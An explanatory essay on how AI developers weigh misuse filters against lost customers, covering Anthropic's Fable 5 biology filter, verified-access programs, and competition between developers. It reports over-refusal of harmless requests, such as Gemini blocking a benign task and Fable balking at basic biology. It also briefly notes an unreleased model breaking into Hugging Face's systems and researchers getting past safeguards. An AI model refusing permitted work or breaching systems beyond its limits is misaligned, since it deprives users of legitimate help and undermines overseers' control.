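Developers can also reward safety and helpfulness separately. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the model earned one reward for a safe final answer and another for first thinking through the harmful interpretation, so that it would learn to recognise one. On harmless prompts, it earned a reward for being helpful, which stopped it from learning to refuse everything. Kim and Kumar report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than in other open models of similar size and type. Commercial pressure could lead to more such work, which would benefit both customers and potential victims. But the work requires research and computing, while simply refusing less has no immediate cost for the developer.

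### From lost conversations to lost sales

No public study seems to connect refusals with cancelled subscriptions or app ratings. The closest evidence comes from *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), which modeled users' choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusal policies affect each developer's share of those choices. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares, but they also refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The strict developers lost some share but kept their lead. However, LMArena is a free testing site, and the people who send risky prompts may not be the ones who pay.

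Business customers can switch models more easily than subscribers can, because their software may already connect to several. *Dual Standards* (2026), for example, tried to use three AI models to judge how heavily other chatbots had moderated their replies, a harmless task. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt on safety grounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed all of them. Google lost a few dollars at most, but a company choosing a model for millions of such requests would notice the same problem in its first trial.

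The invented developer in the earlier example lost an average of $0.50 per false positive. If each cancelled subscription costs it $100 in profit, that is equivalent to one cancellation for every 200 wrongful refusals. At the rate Kireyev measured for GPT-4o in general traffic, 200 refusals would end about 15 conversations early, and only one of those 15 users would have to cancel to produce that loss. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure preceded about 45% of long-term departures, although some of those customers would no doubt have left anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could replace these guesses with measurements by matching refusals in their own logs to later cancellations. Kireyev estimates that labelling the refusals would cost about 30 cents per thousand conversations.

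## Claude Fable 5's biology filter and the move to verified access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a biology filter that it knew would turn away honest customers. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had sold to the public, but it passed almost every biology question, even harmless ones, to an older model. Users complained, and some threatened to cancel. Over the next five months, Anthropic narrowed the filter twice and opened a separate access route for professional biologists.

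### A broad filter instead of a later launch

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted organisations. The public version has stricter classifiers. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and Anthropic explained this the same day.

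Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the newest ones beat software built specifically for work on proteins. Improving a gene therapy and designing a dangerous virus both require that skill.

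Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains why the company released Fable with a filter that blocked nearly all biology. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A precise filter has to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon, although both may need to grow the same pathogen. The broad filter only had to recognise biology, so the company could sell Fable to programmers and financial analysts in the meantime.

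This cautious choice also made commercial sense. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model earns $10 million a week and 5% of its sessions trigger the filter. Even if the developer earned nothing from those sessions, it would lose $500,000 a week, while delaying the release would lose it the full $10 million a week. This example leaves out customers who cancel altogether. A more precise filter would have been better for sales, but Anthropic did not have one in June.

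### What a customer gets after a fallback

Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, describes the process:

1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.
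2. The system runs the blocked request again on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
3. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then fall back again, because the question that triggered the filter is still in the conversation.

Companies that use Fable through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, their software gets no answer, only a notice that the model has stopped.

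Anthropic also earns money from fallback, since it charges for the Opus answer at Opus rates, which were half of Fable's when Fable 5 came out, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. If the biology filter blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for the blocked request too. It says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. But a biologist with an innocent question can pay for two attempts and get the weaker model's answer.

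How much the filters weaken the answers users get depends on the task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of an updated model, reports that the less filtered Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and the filtered Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%, so programmers had a reason to keep paying for Fable, unlike biologists whose every question went to Opus.

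A developer that relies on fallback also needs a second model that is good enough to satisfy customers but too weak to help a terrorist. Over the summer, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 for biology questions, which made each false positive less annoying. In November it was still using Opus 5 for them, although it had been selling Opus 5.5 since September. One possible reason is that Opus 5.5 is too capable in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a test of protein design, ahead of Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. As cheaper models improve, a developer may have to filter the fallback model too, as Anthropic already does.

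### Protest, withdrawal and return

One of the launch safeguards could make Fable's answers worse without notifying the user. It applied to a narrow set of work on building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, WinBuzzer reports. The people affected were often AI researchers, who objected that they could no longer tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, warned that the restriction "could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own".

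In response to the protest, Anthropic apologised and announced on 11 June, two days after the launch, that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. The restriction itself remained. WinBuzzer describes it as a defence against distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, while Anthropic called it a safeguard for "frontier LLM development" in its announcement. Anthropic warned that a visible safeguard might be easier to get around and might produce more false positives at first.

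This restriction also differs from the biology filter in that Anthropic could gain commercially by turning customers away. A researcher who wants help with training software for large models may work for a rival. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, complained that the policy gave Anthropic's own research more freedom than everyone else's.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The company later said the government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

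Fable returned around 1 July, and the complaints grew. Users posted screenshots in which it balked at questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Derya Unutmaz, a physician who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, wrote, "I won't waste any more time with this misanthropic fable!" NDTV Profit reports that others threatened to cancel their subscriptions, but neither the article nor Anthropic gives a figure for how many did.

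Some requests that seemed to have been refused had instead been sent to another model, which is called fallback. The user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, along with a warning that the safeguards had flagged the message. Other users decided that Anthropic had made the model worse during the suspension. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Fallback may be better for users than a refusal, but customers who had paid for the best model and got another one still felt cheated.

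### The August filter

Anthropic put a narrower biology filter on its own services on 6 August. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They had consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier to match.

The change helped people who wanted to understand a symptom, interpret a laboratory result or study for a biology exam, and it gave doctors more help with clinical work. The everyday improvement did not satisfy everyone, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

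In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, again with fewer blocks, though its safeguards still block most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

### What the published percentages count

Anthropic has published several rates for these filters, which are easy to confuse because they count different things.

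| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Average share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback on any subject, at launch |
| 0.03% | Estimated share of traffic affected by the hidden restriction on AI development |
| About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after the August change |
| About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with Fable 5.1 |
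| About 55% fewer | Blocks on all subjects in early testing of Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The 5% includes sessions in which the filter correctly stopped something dangerous, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all customers, which can hide a large effect on a small group. If one customer in a hundred were a biologist, every session with a biologist could trigger a fallback and the average would rise by only about one percentage point. The same applies to the 0.03%, which was negligible for Anthropic's business as a whole but not for someone who trains language models for a living.

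The 85% describes a change in biology fallbacks alone. Its effect on a customer's total depends on what else the customer was asking about:

drop in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of all fallbacks.

In a chat app where people mostly ask about their health, biology might account for 80% of fallbacks, so the new classifier would reduce the total by 68%. In a programming tool where biology accounts for 10%, it would reduce the total by only 8.5%. These shares are hypothetical, but Anthropic's November figures allow a rough estimate of a real mix. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60%, biology blocks by about 40% and all blocks by about 55%. If other categories were negligible, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks before the update.

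Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said that "biology-related fallbacks" had dropped by 85% across its products. In September, it said that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The later description is narrower and fits better with what Anthropic unblocked, which probably helped students a lot but virologists very little.

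### Whether complaints or engineering narrowed the filter

Before anyone complained, Anthropic's launch announcement had called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false positives as quickly as the company could. The August change also took real technical work. If Anthropic had only wanted to quieten its critics, it could have raised the classifier's threshold in an afternoon, which would have let through more dangerous questions as well as more harmless ones.

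It is less clear how much of the improvement came from a better classifier. Anthropic's diagram shows a safety margin of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. The August update moved the boundary into that margin, so some of the 85% came from accepting slightly more risk. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't quantify "generally". Without the rates of missed misuse before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater precision and how much from greater tolerance of risk. Anthropic was more explicit about cybersecurity, attributing part of September's 60% drop to its decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked.

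Anthropic also had a growing commercial interest in biologists. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026) reports that the company had been developing a life sciences business since October 2025. It adds that in the summer of 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research workbench with more than 60 scientific databases. Three weeks after narrowing the filter, the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, according to its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). It had also promoted Fable 5 itself as a tool for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, even though it was sending questions about biological research to Opus.

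The August change fits either motive. Blocking questions about caterpillars prevents almost no misuse, so a company would stop doing it whether it cared about profit, science or its reputation. The topics Anthropic kept blocking are better evidence of its priorities. Drug companies are worth far more to it than people curious about mitochondria, so a developer that cared only about sales would have unblocked molecular design first. The complaints may well have affected how quickly Anthropic fixed the everyday questions, but they did not persuade it to let anonymous customers do virology.

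### Checking the customer as well as the question

For some requests, no classifier can tell from the wording alone whether the user means harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher would ask this, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system. A user's claim to be a vaccine researcher doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because a terrorist could make the same claim.

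Wybitul proposes that developers refuse such requests by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are. In his example, basic biology stays open to everyone, instructions for gene editing require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. This would also hinder attackers who split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions, because the system would refuse many of those questions.

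Verified access need not inconvenience other users much. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. He argues that if a developer applies verified access to requests it would otherwise refuse, the result can only be better than a filter, because legitimate users can still accept the refusal but now have the option to verify.

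That argument works only if the developer would have kept the filter just as broad without verified access. Once the most valuable customers can get around the filter, it loses the developer less revenue, so the developer has less reason to make it more precise for everyone else. If drug companies had kept complaining, the developer might have made the filter more precise, which would have helped graduate students who can't pass the check.

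### What Anthropic and OpenAI unlock, and for whom

Anthropic's route for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, but its other restrictions, including those on cybersecurity, stay in place. At launch, Anthropic said some researchers would be able to join "in the coming weeks". It announced the first participants on 1 September, almost three months later. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply through a public form, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

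The company has a parallel Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems. It first gave them Opus and Sonnet models with weaker filters, and later Mythos. Business customers outside the program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they get fixed. These customers can find vulnerabilities with Mythos but have less freedom to use it for an attack.

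OpenAI uses the same approach for cybersecurity, reserving unrestricted access to its most capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's cyber program after enrolling in OpenAI's and finding the two similar.

For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows in detail what an applicant has to prove. Applicants must give a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they have authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. The terms also cover:

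- channels for reporting misconduct
- controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person responsible for monitoring how staff use the program
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access.

Successful applicants get OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer restrictions. Its most capable model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application.

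### The sales that verification recovers

OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Verified access lets a developer win these customers back without relaxing the filter for everyone. The developer doesn't have to charge them more. Anthropic, for example, sells Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2.

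Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check at less than $2 per user. That is far less than the $100 of profit that the hypothetical developer in earlier examples loses with each cancelled subscription. But an identity check only shows that customers are who they claim to be. Someone also has to read the application, confirm that the institution exists and judge whether its research makes sense.

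Suppose that review costs $500 per organisation, plus $2 per scientist. A drug company with 50 scientists would bring in $5,000 of profit and cost $600 to check, while a laboratory with two scientists would bring in $200 and cost $504. With these invented figures, an organisation needs at least six scientists to be worth checking, and ongoing monitoring would raise that number.

### Customers who can't get through

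Small laboratories also struggle to meet the conditions for access. OpenAI's terms mention "separation of duties for privileged roles", meaning that no one person should control every step, which a start-up with two employees can hardly arrange. OpenAI says its special access program is for select institutions with service agreements, which independent researchers rarely have. Anthropic's rare-disease grants are a partial exception. They are also open to small non-profits, and Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filter might be eligible for exemptions.

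Foreign researchers face other obstacles. In September Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, though it was working with the government to include others at home and abroad. The suspension in June had shown that access can be suspended when a government restricts it by nationality and the developer can't check users' nationality. Some countries also don't issue a biosafety approval that an American developer might recognise. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve researchers from these countries by hand in the meantime, which is fairer but adds to the cost of checking. Virologists in poor countries may therefore have to wait longest, even if their work is valuable.

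Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal. A criminal who can't get past a classifier may find it easier to get hold of a postdoc's password. OpenAI's 24-hour rule helps only after somebody suspects a theft, and by then the intruder may have the answers. An employee with bad intentions can use his own account, since the check confirmed his employer and his job. Developers can reduce these risks by monitoring verified accounts closely, but that links a scientist's real name to unpublished ideas. Wybitul warns of both surveillance and leaks.

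OpenAI passes some of the financial risk to its customers. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms, the customer must cover any resulting damages that OpenAI owes to third parties, unless the customer is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. The requirement seems to apply even if the access was stolen. This gives a laboratory a strong reason to protect its passwords, and it reduces OpenAI's own losses from misuse. But OpenAI can recover only what the laboratory is able to pay, and no laboratory could cover the damages from an epidemic.

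## How more permissive competitors weaken safeguards

A biologist who can't get verified access to Claude Mythos can try another developer's model, and might even pay more for one with fewer access checks. The hypothetical developer in earlier examples chose its filter without considering its rivals, but real developers watch each other. If one loosens its filter and gains customers, the others have a reason to follow, and all of them may end up with weaker filters and hardly any new customers.

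### A game between two developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that AI companies could get stuck in this way. They called it a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. They were writing about responsible development in general, including testing and safety research, but their reasoning also applies to filters.

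Suppose two developers, A and B, each make $10 million a year with strict filters (all figures here are invented). If one loosens its filter while the other stays strict, it takes customers worth $5 million a year from its rival. Each developer that loosens also costs both companies $1 million a year, because legislators and nervous buyers blame the whole industry for the extra misuse. The table shows the resulting profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

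| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A loose | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If B is strict, A makes $14 million by loosening and $10 million by staying strict. If B is loose, A makes $8 million by loosening and $4 million by staying strict. Whatever B does, A makes $4 million more by loosening, and the same is true for B. So both loosen, no customers move, and each developer makes $2 million less than if both had stayed strict.

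Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety, includes a version with two fictional companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, and ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the table. A company does worst if it alone stays strict, because "most high-paying borderline and malicious users" go to its rival. The ranking is an assumption in both the benchmark and the table, and there are no public figures for what real developers would earn in each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more modest claim that a developer risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing.

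The table leaves out the harm to everyone else. If loosening filters cost the two companies nothing, each would make $10 million whether both were strict or both were loose. They would then have no commercial reason to agree on strict filters, however many people the misuse hurt. Askell and colleagues likewise say that a race that harms the public is a collective action problem for the companies only if they dislike the result too.

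### When a strict filter wins

A developer's gain from loosening is

customers won or kept − its own part of the industry's costs − penalties for being loose.

In the example, this is 5 − 1 − 0 = $4 million. Any expected penalty above $4 million a year would make strictness the better choice. A 10% annual chance of a $60 million fine would be enough, since its expected penalty is $6 million a year. The next table shows A's profits with such a penalty and with two other changes.

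| Change to the example | A loose, B strict | Both strict | Both loose | A strict, B loose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Both loosen |
| Every loose developer loses $6 million | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | Both stay strict |
| Only a developer looser than its rival loses $6 million | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Depends on trust |
| Customers worth $2 million leave a looser developer for a stricter one | 7 | 10 | 8 | 11 | Both stay strict |

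A law can punish every loose developer, but a scandal is more likely to punish the one that stands out. Grok looked especially bad in January because its rivals had refused the same requests. When only the looser developer pays, A does best by copying B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Askell and colleagues give a condition for this. If p is the chance, in A's opinion, that B will stay strict, A should stay strict when

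p × (profit if both are strict) + (1 − p) × (profit if only A is strict) > p × (profit if only A is loose) + (1 − p) × (profit if both are loose).

With the figures in the table, a developer can expect to earn more by staying strict only if 10p + 4(1 − p) exceeds 8, where p is the probability that its rival also stays strict. This means p has to be more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks the probability is lower will loosen its safeguards, although both would make more money if both stayed strict.

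Anything that changes one of the four profits also changes how much trust A needs. Buyers who insist on a safety certificate reduce what a developer loses by being the only strict one, and fines reduce what a developer gains by being the only loose one. Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

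Developers also make decisions about safeguards repeatedly. This discourages loosening, because a company that loosens its filter this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year. Developers can easily detect some loosening by sending test questions to each other's public models, but they can't see whether a rival has stopped reviewing flagged accounts.

### What later models add

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or loses reputation. An agency that spends more on safety training reduces these losses and takes business from its competitors. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than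 would maximise their combined profit. The AI provider may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate its fees.

Tsoy's result depends on the agencies paying for the accidents, so it applies much better to a chatbot that insults an agency's customers than to one that helps a swindler rob strangers. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, whereas filters annoy customers when they block legitimate requests. In Tsoy's economic model, a legal minimum for safety leads to more investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

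In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a disaster that would permanently end the profits of two competing firms. The firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible once the better model gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and self-interest leads the firms to hold back, even without a law. In between, either outcome is possible. Both firms would make more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if

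yearly risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing. If safety research moves at half speed and α − β is 10% a year, the firms do better by holding back once the risk reaches 5% a year. They may still race when the risk is higher, because each expects the other to.

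Few kinds of misuse could put two competing AI developers out of business, so a shared threat will seldom keep their filters strict. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

More competitors may weaken safeguards further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The invented example suggests a similar problem with filters. Each developer that loosened its filters cost the industry $2 million and bore half of that itself. If ten equal developers shared the same cost, each would bear only $200,000.

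Developers that are behind may be the most likely to loosen their safeguards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were losing chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A company has more to consider than a player in an idealised game, but a company with few customers has less to lose from a scandal and more to gain by attracting its rivals' customers.

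### OpenAI's plan for adult content

Sexual content is the clearest example of developers competing with different rules. Grok already had a permissive "Spicy" mode when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Altman told critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

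OpenAI first expected to launch this "adult mode" in December. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman instead declared a "code red" that month and told staff to concentrate on the core product until the first quarter of 2026. In January OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether a user is a minor, which the adult mode would need. In March it postponed the launch again to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

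Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In early September there was still no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

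Erotica written for a consenting adult is not misuse, so OpenAI could have allowed it without weakening its safeguards against fraud or weapons. Its announced plan to do so is still what the two-developer game would predict when a competitor has looser rules. Altman's stated reason, however, was that OpenAI should treat adults like adults, and there is no direct evidence that he was responding to Grok.

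OpenAI's retreat looks more like the version of the game with penalties. In *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, Thubron connects investors' worries to the bans and legal threats that xAI faced over Grok images that undressed people. If that is right, a permissive competitor made OpenAI more cautious by showing the risks of permissiveness. But OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week and was moving towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests", so it might have dropped the adult mode even without Grok's example.

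Developers compete more openly on how rarely they block harmless requests. Anthropic, for example, advertised a drop in blocks with Claude Fable 5.2, though fewer blocks need not mean weaker protection. But Al Hasan and Biswas warn that when a developer does make its model more permissive, the companies that build products on it need stronger moderation of their own. The developer gains business while leaving part of the safeguarding to those companies.

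### Whether refusals make customers switch

Customers can easily move between chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chatbots in late 2025 and found that 82.4% used at least two. When asked what frustrated them most, 22.4% mentioned invented answers and 15.3% mentioned censorship, which included refusals of harmless requests. The complaints about censorship were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude.

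In a survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5. This is some of the best public evidence that a developer can attract customers by filtering less. But the rating comes from only 26 people, and the researchers recruited mostly through technology forums, where people probably care more about content policies than the average subscriber does.

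Only six respondents had switched to Grok from another main chatbot, compared with 14 who had switched to Claude, and the survey didn't record why. Most of both groups came from ChatGPT, as one would expect since it had the most users. Claude and ChatGPT attracted the most complaints about censorship but also had the highest average satisfaction, at 3.80 and 3.78, compared with 3.50 for Grok. These differences are too small to show that any of the three satisfied its users better than the others.

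Anthropic's growth shows that a strict developer can have a reputation for refusing too much and still win customers from its main rival. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in its share of the business market.

Anthropic's growth does not show that customers liked the refusals, or even that the refusals lost it no business. Claude had the best score of any chatbot for technical work, 4.00 compared with Grok's 3.31, and businesses may have bought it for programming despite its filters. Programmers also rarely ask about topics the filters block, such as anthrax. Anthropic might have grown faster with looser filters, or more slowly if those filters had led to a scandal. Finding out would require offering similar customers the same model with different filters and seeing who stayed.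 The Menlo survey also predates the much broader biology filter that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is the most permissive kind of competitor, whatever its developer intended. The developer of a closed model runs classifiers on its own servers, where users can't switch them off, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any. They can also remove the model's own refusals by training it a little more on examples in which it answers forbidden questions. The developer can't see what they ask or cut off their access.

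A closed model's filter prevents less harm when blocked users can turn to an open-weight model. The invented filter in the first example blocked 95 cases of misuse for $50,000, or $526 each. If 60 of those 95 users then got what they wanted from an open-weight model, the filter prevented only 35 cases, at about $1,429 each.

A developer that cares only about profit would still count all 95 as prevented, since it avoids the scandals and lawsuits either way. Open-weight models therefore reduce the filter's value to the public more than its value to the company. They can also make the filter more expensive for the company, because honest customers it wrongly blocks can switch to an open-weight model.

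How much a misuse filter on a closed model achieves depends on how far behind open-weight models are. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of software vulnerability in January, and the first open-weight model can do the same in September. The filter keeps that ability from most criminals for eight months. By September the closed developer may have a better model with new abilities to restrict, so the filter can remain useful even though it only delays access to each ability.

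Defenders of filters reply that a delay is often enough. In eight months, software companies can use the closed model to find and fix many of the vulnerabilities. Governments can tighten controls on physical materials, which work no matter which model an attacker uses. Even after September, a large model requires expensive hardware, which deters casual offenders.

Delaying misuse until a comparable open-weight model is available helps only if defenders use the time, which the AI developer usually can't control. Companies leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for years, and a patient attacker can wait for the open-weight model and then use it where nobody can monitor him. The argument for delay is therefore strongest when defenders have already started work and need only months to finish, and weakest when the delay is an excuse for doing nothing.

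### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has a written rule for what to do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company prepares for new AI abilities that could cause severe harm, including in biology and chemistry. In its announcement of the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Before relaxing anything, OpenAI says it would:

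- rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. This argument has some merit if the two models are equally capable and equally easy to use. The clause also limits how far a race to loosen safeguards could go. Two developers that both followed it could not keep becoming more permissive than each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the competitor it was responding to.

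OpenAI's safeguards could still move most of the way down to the level of the least careful developer's. If that developer released a dangerous open-weight model, whose users can remove every safeguard, OpenAI could stay "more protective" by doing almost nothing. The main protection would then be OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk, made while it was losing customers. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause allowing this when OpenAI published it.

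OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, which would require a public acknowledgement. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's accompanying post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, is about strengthening safeguards, not matching a looser competitor. The changes mostly concern models that act dangerously during testing, so we can't infer from them how OpenAI would respond if it began losing customers to a rival with a looser misuse filter.

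### Agreements between competitors

Developers could avoid competitive pressure to weaken safeguards by agreeing on a minimum standard. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the framework covers misuse filters. OpenAI has also argued that international standards would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

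Such agreements may be illegal. Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, and lawyers have warned that American courts could treat coordination among the leading developers as a restriction of output. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks none is necessary. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, objects that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to preserve their lead and write the rules for everyone else. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI could meet a standard that requires costly testing more easily than Cohere could.

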